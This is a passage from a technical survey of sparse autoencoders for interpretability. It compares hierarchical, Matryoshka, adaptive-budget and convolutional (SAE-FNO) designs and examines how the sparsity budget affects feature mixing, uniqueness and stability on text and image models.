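| 2 | TopK, trained at 128 | 0.442 | 0.542 |
| 64 | TopK, trained at 64 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
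| 64 | BatchTopK, trained at 64 | 0.855 | 0.857 |

On a second language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the hierarchical SAE matched or outperformed the others with up to 64 active latents but did worse with 128. Training one dictionary for all budgets can therefore give worse results at the largest budgets.

These results are good evidence that a larger budget need not lower the detection score. They are weaker evidence about how the budget changes the learned features, because the hierarchical SAE has the same latents at both budgets, whereas the ordinary SAEs being compared are two different dictionaries. In the hierarchical SAE, raising the budget from 32 to 128 only adds activations on inputs where a latent ranks between 33rd and 128th. The similar scores suggest that these weaker activations still fit the latent's description.

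### A shared dictionary can still be wrong

A hierarchical SAE has only one dictionary, so its features are stable across budgets. They may still be the wrong features, because the loss includes errors at very small budgets, and small budgets caused mixing on synthetic data.

The earlier two-feature calculation gives an idea of the effect. There, a latent for f1 tilted towards f0 by 17 degrees at a budget of one and by nothing at a budget of two. Suppose f0 appears alone with probability a = 0.3, f1 appears alone with probability b = 0.3, and both appear together with probability c = 0.1. Averaging the errors at the two budgets, as the hierarchical loss does, gives

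$$E(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,b\sin^2 t + c\,(1-\sin 2t)\,\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a+b+2c)\sin^2 t .$$

The average is lowest at a tilt t of about 5 degrees, where tan 2t = 2c/(a + 2b + 2c). Including the larger budget reduces the mixing but doesn't remove it.

The second theorem of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso implies the same for more features, again for a tied SAE without constant terms. The correct dictionary already minimizes the error for any budget large enough to include all the active features. For smaller budgets, some small tilt of the dictionary lowers the error, so it also lowers the average error across budgets. A hierarchical SAE might still mix features less than an ordinary SAE with a very small budget, but Balagansky and colleagues did not test this on data with known features.

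The researcher still has to choose K. Training an SAE with K = 256 instead of K = 128 changes the loss and may change the features it learns.

### Matryoshka SAEs nest dictionary sizes

Matryoshka SAEs also combine several reconstruction errors in one loss, but each error is for a different dictionary size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 65,536 latents to reconstruct each input five times: from the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and all of them. The loss is the sum of the five errors.

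HierarchicalTopK ranks the latents separately for each input, so any latent can come first. In a Matryoshka SAE, the order of the latents is fixed. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every input without the later ones, which pushes them towards general features, and the later latents can be more specific.

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found an example of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also learned a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names had no such gaps.

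On Gemma 2 2B they trained five Matryoshka SAEs, with an average L0 of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They measured absorption with latents that should detect a word's first letter. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The Matryoshka SAEs' reconstructions were slightly worse than BatchTopK's throughout, but at larger L0 both harmed the model's predictions about equally little. The Matryoshka SAEs also beat BatchTopK at every L0 on sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent can predict a known property of a text. They had no such advantage on small models trained on board games. On a chess model with 512 dimensions, they fell slightly behind other SAEs once L0 reached about 150, possibly because 150 latents are a large share of 512 dimensions.

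Each L0 has its own SAE, so these results measure feature quality at each budget, not whether the features stay the same across budgets. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear at another sparsity level or in another training run.

The nesting may also introduce some mixing, because the first 2,048 latents act as a narrow SAE, and Chanin and colleagues found the most mixing in narrow SAEs. But Bussmann and colleagues found that the decoder directions of Matryoshka SAEs overlapped less than those of other SAE types. They also tested a Matryoshka SAE on synthetic data, where it recovered the true features almost exactly. However, that SAE had one latent for each feature, and training adjusted the penalty to reach the true L0 of about 1.23, so the test doesn't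 show how the method performs with a wrong budget.

### Budgets that change with the input

A fixed budget leads TopK to mix features when some inputs have more than K active features. A budget that tracked the number of active features in each input could prevent this.

BatchTopK already lets the number of active latents vary, but Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, call this variation largely incidental. They argue that an input may produce several high scores because of redundancy or noise, rather than because it contains several distinct features.

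Yao and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK Sparse Autoencoders*, set the budget according to how complex a text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages from 0 to 10 on properties such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. A linear model then learned to predict the rating c from the activation vector of the passage's last token, and a smooth curve converts the prediction into a budget between 20 and 320. The budgets in their printed examples fit the curve

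$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-0.6\,(c-5)}} .$$

A list of French job titles with a predicted rating of 3.18 gets a budget of 95 latents, while a particle physics passage with a predicted rating of 9.19 gets 298. Only 242 latents were active on the physics passage, so the budget is an upper limit here too.

On eight language models, AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other kinds of SAE at comparable L0. But every SAE in the comparison was trained on only 250,000 activation vectors, compared with 500 million tokens for the Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, so the ranking could change with longer training. AdaptiveK also had less absorption than SAEs trained on 2,000 times as much data, but this may be because a briefly trained SAE has not yet learned the specific latents that cause absorption.

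The larger difficulty is that a complexity rating describes a whole passage, while the SAE reconstructs the activation vector of one token, so the rating is not a count of the features in that vector. Yao and Du show that more complex texts receive larger budgets, but the curve that converts ratings to budgets makes that almost certain. Their lower reconstruction error doesn't show that the budgets match the number of features either, since on synthetic data a dictionary of mixed features could have a lower error than the correct one.

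SoftSAE uses a small network to predict k for each input, without complexity ratings. The SAE gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to k. These weights change smoothly, so the network can learn from the reconstruction error which inputs need more latents. Towards the end of training, Stępień and colleagues replace the weights with ordinary top-k selection, because an SAE can otherwise store information in latents with tiny weights. A penalty keeps the average predicted k near a target that the researcher still has to choose.

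Wang, Zhang and colleagues use no sparsity target in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*. Their SAE compares the input with a set of learned concept vectors and reconstructs it as a weighted average of vectors derived from them. A function called sparsemax turns the comparison scores into weights by subtracting a threshold from every score and setting negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold for each input so that the weights add up to 1. With scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.55 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With scores of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 1 and only the first concept is active. More concepts are therefore active when the highest scores are close together. Training can still change the average L0 by scaling all the scores up or down, which widens or narrows the gaps between them.

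Wang and colleagues tested this mainly on CLIP, a model that links images with text. They reconstructed its image activations from only the concepts most often active for each class, then measured how well CLIP could still classify the images. With one concept per class, accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, was 3.1% for an ordinary ReLU SAE, 7.9% with sparsemax added, and 10.9% with both sparsemax and the attention design. On GPT-2 Small, the method also had the lowest reconstruction error at every dictionary size, but they don't report its L0 in that comparison, so the lower error may come from using more latents.

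On ImageNet the sparsemax SAE used 24 concepts per input on average. Wang and colleagues retrained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 24 in place of the usual 32 and compared their accuracy, in percent, on a set of food photographs:

| Concepts used | TopK, k = 32 | TopK, k = 24 | BatchTopK, k = 32 | BatchTopK, k = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 24.4 | 37.9 | 44.5 |
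| 10 | 30.2 | 42.9 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| 50 | 57.9 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| All | 55.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 | 75.6 |

BatchTopK improved in every row, though often only slightly. TopK improved in three rows and became clearly worse in two. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method can estimate a good k for other SAEs. A k of 24 looks like a sensible first value to try, but the comparison covers only two budgets on one dataset, so there is little reason to think 24 is the number of features in a typical image.

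## How dense and convolutional autoencoders spend the same budget

Counting the features in an image is harder than counting them in a single token of text, because the same feature can appear in several places. If an edge appears three times, a dense autoencoder that takes in the whole image needs three active latents, while a convolutional autoencoder can use one feature at three positions. A budget of k = 24 therefore limits the two autoencoders differently.

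### A convolutional network can have a dense SAE

"Convolutional" can describe either the SAE or the network it is used to study. A convolutional network slides small sets of weights across an image and produces a feature map, a grid with one activation vector at each position. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained an ordinary dense SAE on vectors from ten positions per image in a convolutional network, one vector at a time. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar design on ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, which was trained to recognise aircraft.

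Running such an SAE separately at every position of a feature map is a 1×1 convolution. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this operation as a fully connected layer applied at every pixel with the same weights. The SAE uses one dictionary for all positions, so it can detect the same feature anywhere, but it encodes each position using only the activations at that position. The budget also applies per position, so with k = 32, a 14 × 14 feature map can have up to 6,272 active values.

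In the aircraft experiments, the classifier's evidence seems to be spread over several features and positions, so looking at one position at a time may miss some of it. Blurring the image regions picked out by SAE latents reduced the evidence more than blurring random regions did, especially when the blur included the surrounding 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Suppressing the latents had a much smaller effect and never changed the final prediction.

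*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the SAE a convolutional encoder with a larger window, so a latent's score at one position also depends on neighbouring positions. The decoder is unchanged, so an active latent still adds one vector at one position. In a standard convolutional autoencoder, the decoder is also convolutional, and each learned feature covers several positions.

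In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) compare SAEs that take in a whole image or patch at once. They train the SAEs directly on pixels, so there is no second network whose effects could be confused with the SAE's.

### The two decoders

Leaving out the constant vector, the dense and convolutional decoders compute

$$\hat{x}_{\text{dense}} = \sum_{i} z_i\, w_i, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{conv}} = \sum_{c} D_c * z_c .$$

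The dense decoder is the one introduced earlier, with a single number zᵢ for each latent. In the convolutional decoder, D_c is a small kernel and z_c is a map with one activation value for each position. The star stands for convolution,

$$(D * z)(t) = \sum_{u} z(u)\, D(t-u),$$

which places a copy of the kernel at every active position, scales it by the value there, and adds the copies together where they overlap.

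The pattern (1, 2, 1) can start at any of 8 positions in a signal of length 10. A dense SAE may need a separate latent for each position, each with 10 entries, while a convolutional SAE needs one kernel with 3 entries. If the pattern appears at positions 2 and 7, the signal is (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0). The dense SAE adds two different latents to reconstruct it, and the convolutional SAE uses the same kernel twice.

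| Content of the signal | Dense SAE | Convolutional SAE |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the pattern | k = 1 | k = 1, at one position |
| Two copies | k = 2 | k = 1, at two positions |
| One copy each of two patterns | k = 2 | k = 2, at one position each |

The dense SAE could also build any signal from ten latents of one entry each, but each copy of the pattern would then require k = 3. If the two copies always appeared together, it could store the pair as a single latent and reconstruct both with k = 1. The features a dense SAE learns therefore depend on both what patterns look like and where they tend to appear.

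A convolutional SAE has more capacity than a dense SAE with the same k. At k = 1, the dense SAE can only scale one stored vector, while the convolutional SAE can place its kernel at all 8 positions with a different strength at each, so it has eight numbers to adjust. A convolutional SAE therefore also needs a limit on how many positions it can use.

### Concept sparsity and domain sparsity

Tolooshams and colleagues call the two limits concept sparsity and domain sparsity. Concept sparsity, k, is the maximum number of kernels that can be active for an input. Domain sparsity, s, is the maximum number of positions at which each active kernel can appear, sometimes given as a fraction of all positions. An input can therefore have at most k × s active values when s is a number of positions.

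*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) describes an early version of domain sparsity. During training, the method keeps only the largest value in each feature map and sets the rest to zero, which corresponds to s = 1. An autoencoder with 16 maps therefore has 16 active values. The method removes this limit after training.

Tolooshams and colleagues apply both limits, in two steps. The encoder first computes a full map v_c for every kernel c. The SAE ranks the kernels by the energy of their maps,

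$$\lVert v_c \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_u v_c(u)^2},$$

keeps the k kernels with the most energy, and sets all the other maps to zero. It then keeps the s strongest positions in each remaining map.

The order of the steps can affect the result, as a small invented example shows. Three kernels have these maps over four positions:

| Kernel | Map | Energy | Kept with k = 1, s = 1 | Kept with k = 2, s = 1 |
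|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3, 3, 0) | 5.2 | one of the 3s | one of the 3s |
| B | (0, 5, 0, 0) | 5.0 | nothing | the 5 |
| C | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 2.4 | nothing | nothing |

With k = 1 and s = 1, the SAE selects kernel A because it has the most total energy, then drops most of that energy. It also loses kernel B's 5, the largest value in the table. Ranking by energy favours kernels that respond weakly in many places, even when s is too small to keep most of those responses.

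### Kernels stored as frequencies

The main model in these experiments is SAE-FNO, where FNO stands for Fourier neural operator, a type of network that learns mappings between functions. SAE-FNO stores each kernel as a set of frequencies instead of a grid of pixel values. Its decoder is

$$\hat{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big(\sum_c W_c \cdot \mathcal{F} z_c\Big), \qquad W_c = \mathcal{F} D_c,$$

where ℱ is the Fourier transform. Convolving two signals is the same as multiplying their Fourier transforms, so this is the convolutional decoder from before in a different form.

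The frequency form lets a researcher keep only the lower frequencies, which forces the kernels to be smooth. It also lets the kernels extend across the whole image, rather than only a small window such as 5 × 5 pixels.

Tolooshams and colleagues show when these differences disappear. SAE-FNO and a convolutional SAE compute the same activation maps if W_c is the Fourier transform of D_c for every kernel. They also learn in the same way, apart from a constant factor in the learning rate, if SAE-FNO keeps all frequencies and restricts its kernels to the same window as the convolutional SAE. The proofs assume an encoder that refines its activation maps over many steps, as in the synthetic experiments, rather than computing them in a single pass.

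In the image experiments, SAE-FNO doesn't have the window restriction, and in many of them it keeps only some of the frequencies. Results for SAE-FNO therefore don't necessarily apply to every convolutional SAE.

SAE-FNO is also slower to train. On inputs of 32 × 32 pixels with 1,000 concepts, the dense SAE processed 10,551 images per second in training and SAE-FNO processed 1,515.

### What the same k buys on real images

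Tolooshams and colleagues trained a dense SAE and an SAE-FNO, each with 1,000 concepts, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The SAE-FNO kept all frequencies and had a domain sparsity of 0.005, or about 5 of the 1,024 positions. They then repeated the training after shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. The table gives the share of variance explained, and its second column is k times five.

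| k | Active values in SAE-FNO (at most, roughly) | Dense SAE | SAE-FNO | SAE-FNO, shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.065 | 0.192 | 0.074 |
| 50 | 250 | 0.177 | 0.408 | 0.255 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.230 | 0.508 | 0.373 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 0.584 | 0.772 | 0.687 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.721 | 0.854 | 0.805 |

SAE-FNO explains far more of the variance than the dense SAE at equal k, but not when the two have roughly the same number of active values. SAE-FNO with k = 10 has about 50 active values and explains 0.192 of the variance, while the dense SAE with k = 50 explains 0.177. With about 500 active values, the dense SAE explains 0.584 and SAE-FNO explains 0.508.

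Counting active values isn't a fair way to compare the two budgets either. At k = 500, the dense SAE uses half of its dictionary, so its code is hardly sparse. SAE-FNO's active values can also be selected from far more candidates, since 1,000 kernels at 1,024 positions give about a million kernel-position pairs, compared with 1,000 latents in the dense SAE. Tolooshams and colleagues acknowledge that k is not directly equivalent in the two designs, and say they are comparing how efficiently each SAE reuses its concepts.

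The shuffled images help explain the gap. A dense SAE doesn't use the fact that two pixels are neighbours, and shuffling changed its results by less than 0.002 at every budget. SAE-FNO fell from 0.192 to 0.074 at k = 10, losing most of its advantage. The drop grew to about 0.15 at k = 50, then shrank to about 0.05 at k = 1,000. SAE-FNO's extra active values are useful mainly when the same local pattern occurs in many places, and shuffling removes such patterns.

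### The moving-digit test

Reusing a kernel at several positions should also help when an object moves. Tolooshams and colleagues tested this by placing handwritten digits on a 48 × 48 pixel canvas and moving each one in a straight line over 20 frames. Both SAEs had 1,000 concepts and processed each frame separately, and their training did not encourage similar codes for neighbouring frames.

They listed the k most active concepts in each frame and compared each list with the next frame's. They then divided the number of concepts on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share five concepts, the result is 5/15, or about 0.33. SAE-FNO scored close to 1, and the active positions of its top three concepts followed the path of the digit. The dense SAE kept switching concepts as the digit moved. The pattern was the same at k = 25 and k = 50.

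This test compares SAE-FNO only with the dense SAE, so it can't show that the Fourier form causes the high score. An ordinary convolutional SAE should do about as well, because the design nearly guarantees a high score. If the digit moves by a few pixels on an empty canvas, every map moves with it, the energies stay the same, and the SAE selects the same kernels.

The dense SAE's latents are tied to fixed pixels, so it has to switch to different ones when the digit moves. This switching isn't a reconstruction error, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to interpret the latents, because the same digit is represented differently in each frame.

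Tolooshams and colleagues call this result concept stability. It concerns which features of one trained SAE stay active when the input changes, so it is closer to stability across rewordings than to stability across budgets.

### When a sparse code is unique

Reusing kernels makes it hard to tell which copy of a kernel produced a signal, because two copies of a smooth kernel one pixel apart look almost the same. A classical result gives the number of dictionary elements that can be active before such ambiguities become possible.

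Suppose a dictionary contains the directions e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and d = (1, 1)/√2. The signal (2, 1) equals both 2e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + √2 d. Both codes use two elements, so sparsity doesn't determine which one to use.

Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, study this problem for dictionaries whose elements are not at right angles. If μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different elements, a code is the only sparsest one for its signal if its number of active elements is less than

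$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

With μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so codes with up to five active elements are safe. In the two-dimensional example, μ is 0.71 and the limit is 1.2, so only codes with one active element are safe.

If two different codes with at most n elements each give the same signal, subtracting one from the other leaves a weighted sum of at most 2n elements that equals zero. The other elements in that sum must cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each can cancel at most a share μ of it, so there must be at least 1/μ others, or 1 + 1/μ elements in total. Two such codes therefore can't exist if 2n is less than 1 + 1/μ.

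### The local version for convolution

In a convolutional dictionary, every kernel at every position counts as a separate element, so the classical condition limits the number of active values in the whole signal, however long it is. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, point out that this limit is much too strict, because kernels that are far apart don't overlap and can't be confused.

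For convolutional codes, sparsity can be measured with a local count of active values instead of the total. For a kernel of length n, a *stripe* is the group of 2n − 1 neighbouring positions at which a kernel can overlap a given window of length n. A code is provably the sparsest by this local measure if its densest stripe has fewer than 0.5(1 + 1/μ) active values, which is the same limit as for the total count.

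The paper's numerical test used two kernels of length 64 with a μ of 0.09, which gives a limit of about 6. The classical condition allows a signal of length 640 to have six active values in total, while the local condition allows six in every stripe of 127 positions, or about 30 in all. Under the local condition, a longer signal could have more.

Papyan and colleagues also prove that, under this condition, two standard algorithms will find the correct code if given the dictionary. In a test with random arrangements, both algorithms succeeded well beyond the limit, because the theorem covers the worst possible arrangement. The guarantee doesn't cover an SAE with a single-pass encoder, which also has to learn the dictionary.

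### Recovery as the active values become more crowded

Tolooshams and colleagues tested how crowding affects the learning of the dictionary. They made synthetic signals from ten true features, each a wave of a single frequency with a length of h = 99 samples. The signals had m = 1,000 samples. With k active kernels at s positions each, a signal has ks active values, and a window as long as one kernel covers a share h/m of it. The expected number of active values in the window is

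$$r = \frac{k\,s\,h}{m}.$$

With k = 3 and s = 2, this gives r = 3 × 2 × 99 / 1000, or about 0.59. The SAEs started from a dictionary with an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to the true features. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the similarity after training, over five seeds.

| r | k | s | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 0.89 ± 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 1 | 0.94 ± 0.03 |
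| 0.40 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 ± 0.07 |
| 0.59 | 3 | 2 | 0.89 ± 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 2 | 0.82 ± 0.14 |
| 1.19 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 ± 0.13 |
| 1.39 | 7 | 2 | 0.82 ± 0.15 |
| 2.38 | 3 | 8 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| 4.75 | 3 | 16 | 0.56 ± 0.02 |

Recovery is good up to an r of about 1 and poor above 2. An average similarity of 0.56 is below the 0.7 that researchers often require to count two features as the same.

Tolooshams and colleagues connect this decline to the uniqueness condition. The largest similarity was 0.31 between waves of different frequencies, which gives a limit of about 2.1, and 0.98 between shifted copies of the same wave, which gives a limit of about 1.01. A guarantee that covers shifted copies therefore allows only one active value per stripe.

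The table agrees with this limit less closely than it appears to. The theorem concerns the densest stripe, while r is an average. A stripe here is also 197 positions wide, about twice the window used for r. With k = 3 and s = 2, a stripe contains 1.18 active values on average, and when six values are spread over 1,000 samples, at least two almost always fall in the same stripe. Nearly every signal in that setting therefore breaks the strict condition, yet the final similarity was 0.89. The theorem also concerns codes for a known dictionary, whereas the table measures whether training found the dictionary. The results fit the idea that crowding makes recovery harder, but they don't test the theorem.

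Tolooshams and colleagues also conclude that adding positions does more harm than adding kernels at the same r, because shifted copies of one wave are so easily confused. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The closest comparison in the table is between k = 3, s = 4 and k = 7, s = 2. The setting with more positions did worse, at 0.75 against 0.82, even though its r was slightly lower, but this gap is about half the standard deviation across seeds. Both of the very poor results come from runs with many positions per kernel, and no run reached a similar r by using more kernels.

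A dense SAE can also do well on this kind of data. In a separate test with k = 3 and s = 2, it scored 0.868 for recovering the ten waves, and SAE-FNO scored 0.863. With noise added, the dense SAE scored 0.798 and SAE-FNO scored 0.853, or 0.890 when it kept only 151 frequencies. The scores use cross-correlation, which compares two waves at different shifts. A dense latent can therefore score well by matching a wave in one place, although the SAE would need other latents to represent the same wave elsewhere.

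## Image patches: what dense and convolutional autoencoders learn as the budget grows

On the synthetic waves, a dense SAE and a convolutional one recovered the true features about equally well, but that test used a single budget. On real images, Tolooshams and colleagues raised k from 10 to 1,000 for a dense SAE and for SAE-FNO, the convolutional design that stores its kernels as frequencies. Only SAE-FNO's features kept their structure. Much of this difference seems to come from SAE-FNO's second budget, the limit on positions, which stayed fixed while k rose.

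### The sweeps

All the SAEs in these sweeps have 1,000 latents or kernels and learn from pixels rather than from a network's activations, so their features are simple patterns such as strokes and edges. MNIST digits go in unchanged. For photographs, Tolooshams and colleagues first even out the contrast of each patch and then whiten it, which removes most of the correlation between neighbouring pixels. They show pictures of the learned features at these budgets:

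| Data | Size in pixels | Numbers per input | Budgets (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 patches | 8 × 8 | 192 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Whole CIFAR-10 images | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 25 to 200 |
| ImageNet patches | 16 × 16 | 768 | 25 to 500 |

A small colour patch contains 192 numbers and a whole image contains 3,072, so a dictionary of 1,000 features is about five times the size of the patch but only a third the size of the image. The same k can therefore be ample for small patches but restrictive for whole images. At k = 100, the dense SAE explained 98% of the variance in the small patches and 23% in the whole images.

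### The Hoyer score

To describe the shape of a feature with one number, Tolooshams and colleagues use the Hoyer score, which measures how far a vector is concentrated on a few of its entries. For a vector v with d entries,

$$\text{Hoyer}(v) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert v \rVert_1 / \lVert v \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1},$$

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖v‖₂ is the length of the vector. With four entries, √d is 2, and the scores are:

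| Vector | ‖v‖₁ | ‖v‖₂ | Hoyer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Tolooshams and colleagues interpret scores near 1 as localized features and scores near 0 as dense ones. But the score doesn't depend on the order of the entries. The vector (1, 0, 0, 1) also scores 0.59, although its two active entries are at opposite ends.

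For an 8 × 8 grey patch, the formula gives a score of 0.71 to both a bright 3 × 3 square and nine bright pixels scattered at random. Random noise scores about 0.23, which makes it more "localized" by this measure than regular stripes across the whole patch, which score about 0.11. The score is useful for detecting that features have changed shape, but seeing whether they have any recognisable structure requires looking at them.

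### Dense features lose their structure

On the 8 × 8 patches, the dense SAE's features changed visibly as k rose from 25 to 50 to 200. Tolooshams and colleagues describe them as losing structure and failing to capture local patterns. At k = 1,000, when every latent can be active on every patch, the features looked like noise. The distribution of Hoyer scores also shifted with k on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet patches, the features of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs changed in visibly similar ways, so switching between these methods doesn't prevent the changes.

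The noise at k = 1,000 is expected when the budget is far too large, because many different dictionaries then reconstruct the input equally well, as on synthetic data. Any 192 directions at right angles to each other, together with their opposites, can reproduce every patch exactly, using only 384 of the 1,000 latents. From k = 192 upwards, a dictionary of random directions can therefore reconstruct every patch as well as a dictionary of edges.

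The reconstruction results fit this explanation. The share of variance explained rose from 0.589 at k = 10 to 0.999 at k = 200, then stayed between 0.986 and 0.996 up to k = 1,000. At the larger budgets the dense SAE is hardly sparse, so few researchers would want to use it.

The changes between k = 25 and k = 50 matter more in practice because the SAE's reconstructions were still incomplete at those budgets, explaining 80% and 93% of the variance. The dense features also changed substantially on whole images as k rose from 25 to 200, even though a dictionary of 1,000 latents can't span the images' 3,072 dimensions.

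On MNIST, Makhzani and Frey found more local features at k = 100 than at k = 40, so features may not become steadily less local as k rises. Locality could rise and then fall as k grows. When very few latents can be active, each has to cover a large part of the digit. A larger budget lets each one cover a small part, but a budget much larger than necessary removes the pressure to learn local parts.

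The rule that selects which latents are active also affects the features learned. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several kinds of dense SAE on MNIST, with 1,000 latents and a k of 10. The most frequently active latents looked like pen strokes with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but like whole digits with ReLU. Costa and colleagues varied k only to compare reconstruction, so they don't show whether the strokes would remain at another budget.

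They also tested an SAE that selects its latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. The latents with the highest average activation looked like clean, whole digits, and the SAE tended to select them first and add pen strokes later. In this design k is the number of steps, so stopping a trained SAE early would mostly remove the pen strokes and keep the whole digits.

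Features can overlap little without having kept their structure. On CIFAR-10, Tolooshams and colleagues compared the cosine similarities within each dictionary at budgets from 10 to 700. The dense SAE's cosines clustered near zero, while SAE-FNO's were more spread out. Costa and colleagues attribute the near-zero cosines of ordinary SAEs to the encoder, which computes all its scores in one pass and so works best when latents don't overlap.

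Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's c_dec can't detect this loss of structure, because random directions in 192 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.06.

### The limit on positions

SAE-FNO's features were wave-like filters on small patches and waves confined to one area on larger images. Raising k brought more of them into use, but their shapes stayed similar even at k = 1,000, where SAE-FNO has no limit on the number of active kernels.

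The comparison at k = 1,000, the maximum, is uneven because only SAE-FNO still had a sparsity limit. The dense SAE could use all of its latents, but each SAE-FNO kernel could appear at only one of the 64 positions in a patch. At most 1,000 of SAE-FNO's 64,000 possible activation values, or about 1.6%, could therefore be non-zero.

Tolooshams and colleagues also trained SAE-FNO without the limit on positions, at k = 25, 50 and 200. The features were no longer localized, even though the limit on kernels and the Fourier form remained. They conclude that the benefit comes from combining feature maps with domain sparsity rather than from the Fourier form alone.

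They also found that changing the limit on positions changes the structure of SAE-FNO's features, and they present this as a useful way to control that structure. SAE-FNO's features therefore depend on a sparsity budget too, but more on the number of positions than on k. A sweep over k alone can't reveal this. Researchers who use such an SAE have to justify their choice of domain sparsity, just as users of a dense SAE have to justify k.

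### Kernel size

An ordinary convolutional SAE has the same two limits as SAE-FNO. If the limit on positions were the whole explanation, its features should be about equally stable. Tolooshams and colleagues tested this on whole CIFAR-10 images, allowing each active kernel five positions. For each design, they trained SAEs at several values of k and calculated the mean, median and mode of the Hoyer scores in each dictionary. They then measured how much each of these numbers varied across the values of k:

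| SAE | Variance of mean (×10⁻⁴) | Variance of median (×10⁻⁴) | Variance of mode (×10⁻⁴) | Best R² at any k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 5 × 5 kernels | 7.11 | 6.66 | 4.04 | 0.602 |
| Convolutional, 10 × 10 | 18.9 | 35.5 | 58.8 | 0.678 |
| Convolutional, 15 × 15 | 26.3 | 69.7 | 91.5 | 0.710 |
| Convolutional, 20 × 20 | 6.55 | 71.0 | 64.6 | 0.845 |
| SAE-FNO, 24 frequencies | 6.40 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.795 |
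| SAE-FNO, all 32 frequencies | 1.61 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.945 |

R² is the share of variance explained. If the median R² values at three budgets were 0.57, 0.60 and 0.63, their variance would be 6 × 10⁻⁴. If they were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, it would be 67 × 10⁻⁴. The smallest and largest kernels in the table have variances close to these two.

In convolutional SAEs, larger kernels reconstruct images better, but by the median their shapes are less stable as k changes. SAE-FNO with all its frequencies has the best reconstruction and median stability. With 24 frequencies, its median stability is still very high, but it reconstructs images less well than the convolutional SAE with 20 × 20 kernels.

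The variance of the mean follows a different order. It rises with kernel size up to 15 × 15, then falls to 6.55 at 20 × 20, the lowest of the four convolutional SAEs. With 20 × 20 kernels, the typical feature's score therefore changed a lot with k, while the average score changed little. This can happen if some features become more concentrated while others spread out. Judged by the variance of the mean, SAE-FNO with 24 frequencies is barely more stable than the convolutional SAEs with the smallest and largest kernels. The table doesn't include variation across seeds, so small differences like these may not mean much.

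Tolooshams and colleagues attribute the greater stability of small kernels to their stronger bias towards local patterns. Some of that stability may come from how the score is calculated. To compare a small kernel with a feature that covers the whole image, one would place the kernel on the full 32 × 32 grid and count the remaining pixels as zeros. On a grey image, a 5 × 5 kernel then can't score below about 0.87, whatever its weights, while a 20 × 20 kernel can score anything from 0.39 to 1. If Tolooshams and colleagues calculated the scores this way, the median for small kernels could not have changed much.

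Kernel size also can't explain why SAE-FNO is so stable, because its kernels can cover the whole image. Tolooshams and colleagues prove an equivalence which implies that an SAE-FNO with all its frequencies should learn in the same way as a convolutional SAE with 32 × 32 kernels. If the trend in the medians continued, a convolutional SAE with kernels that large would be very unstable, but SAE-FNO has the most stable median in the table.

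Either the trend reverses above 20 × 20, or the difference comes from training. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the image experiments use AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Storing a kernel as frequencies can therefore change what it learns. Training a convolutional SAE with 32 × 32 kernels would help distinguish these explanations.

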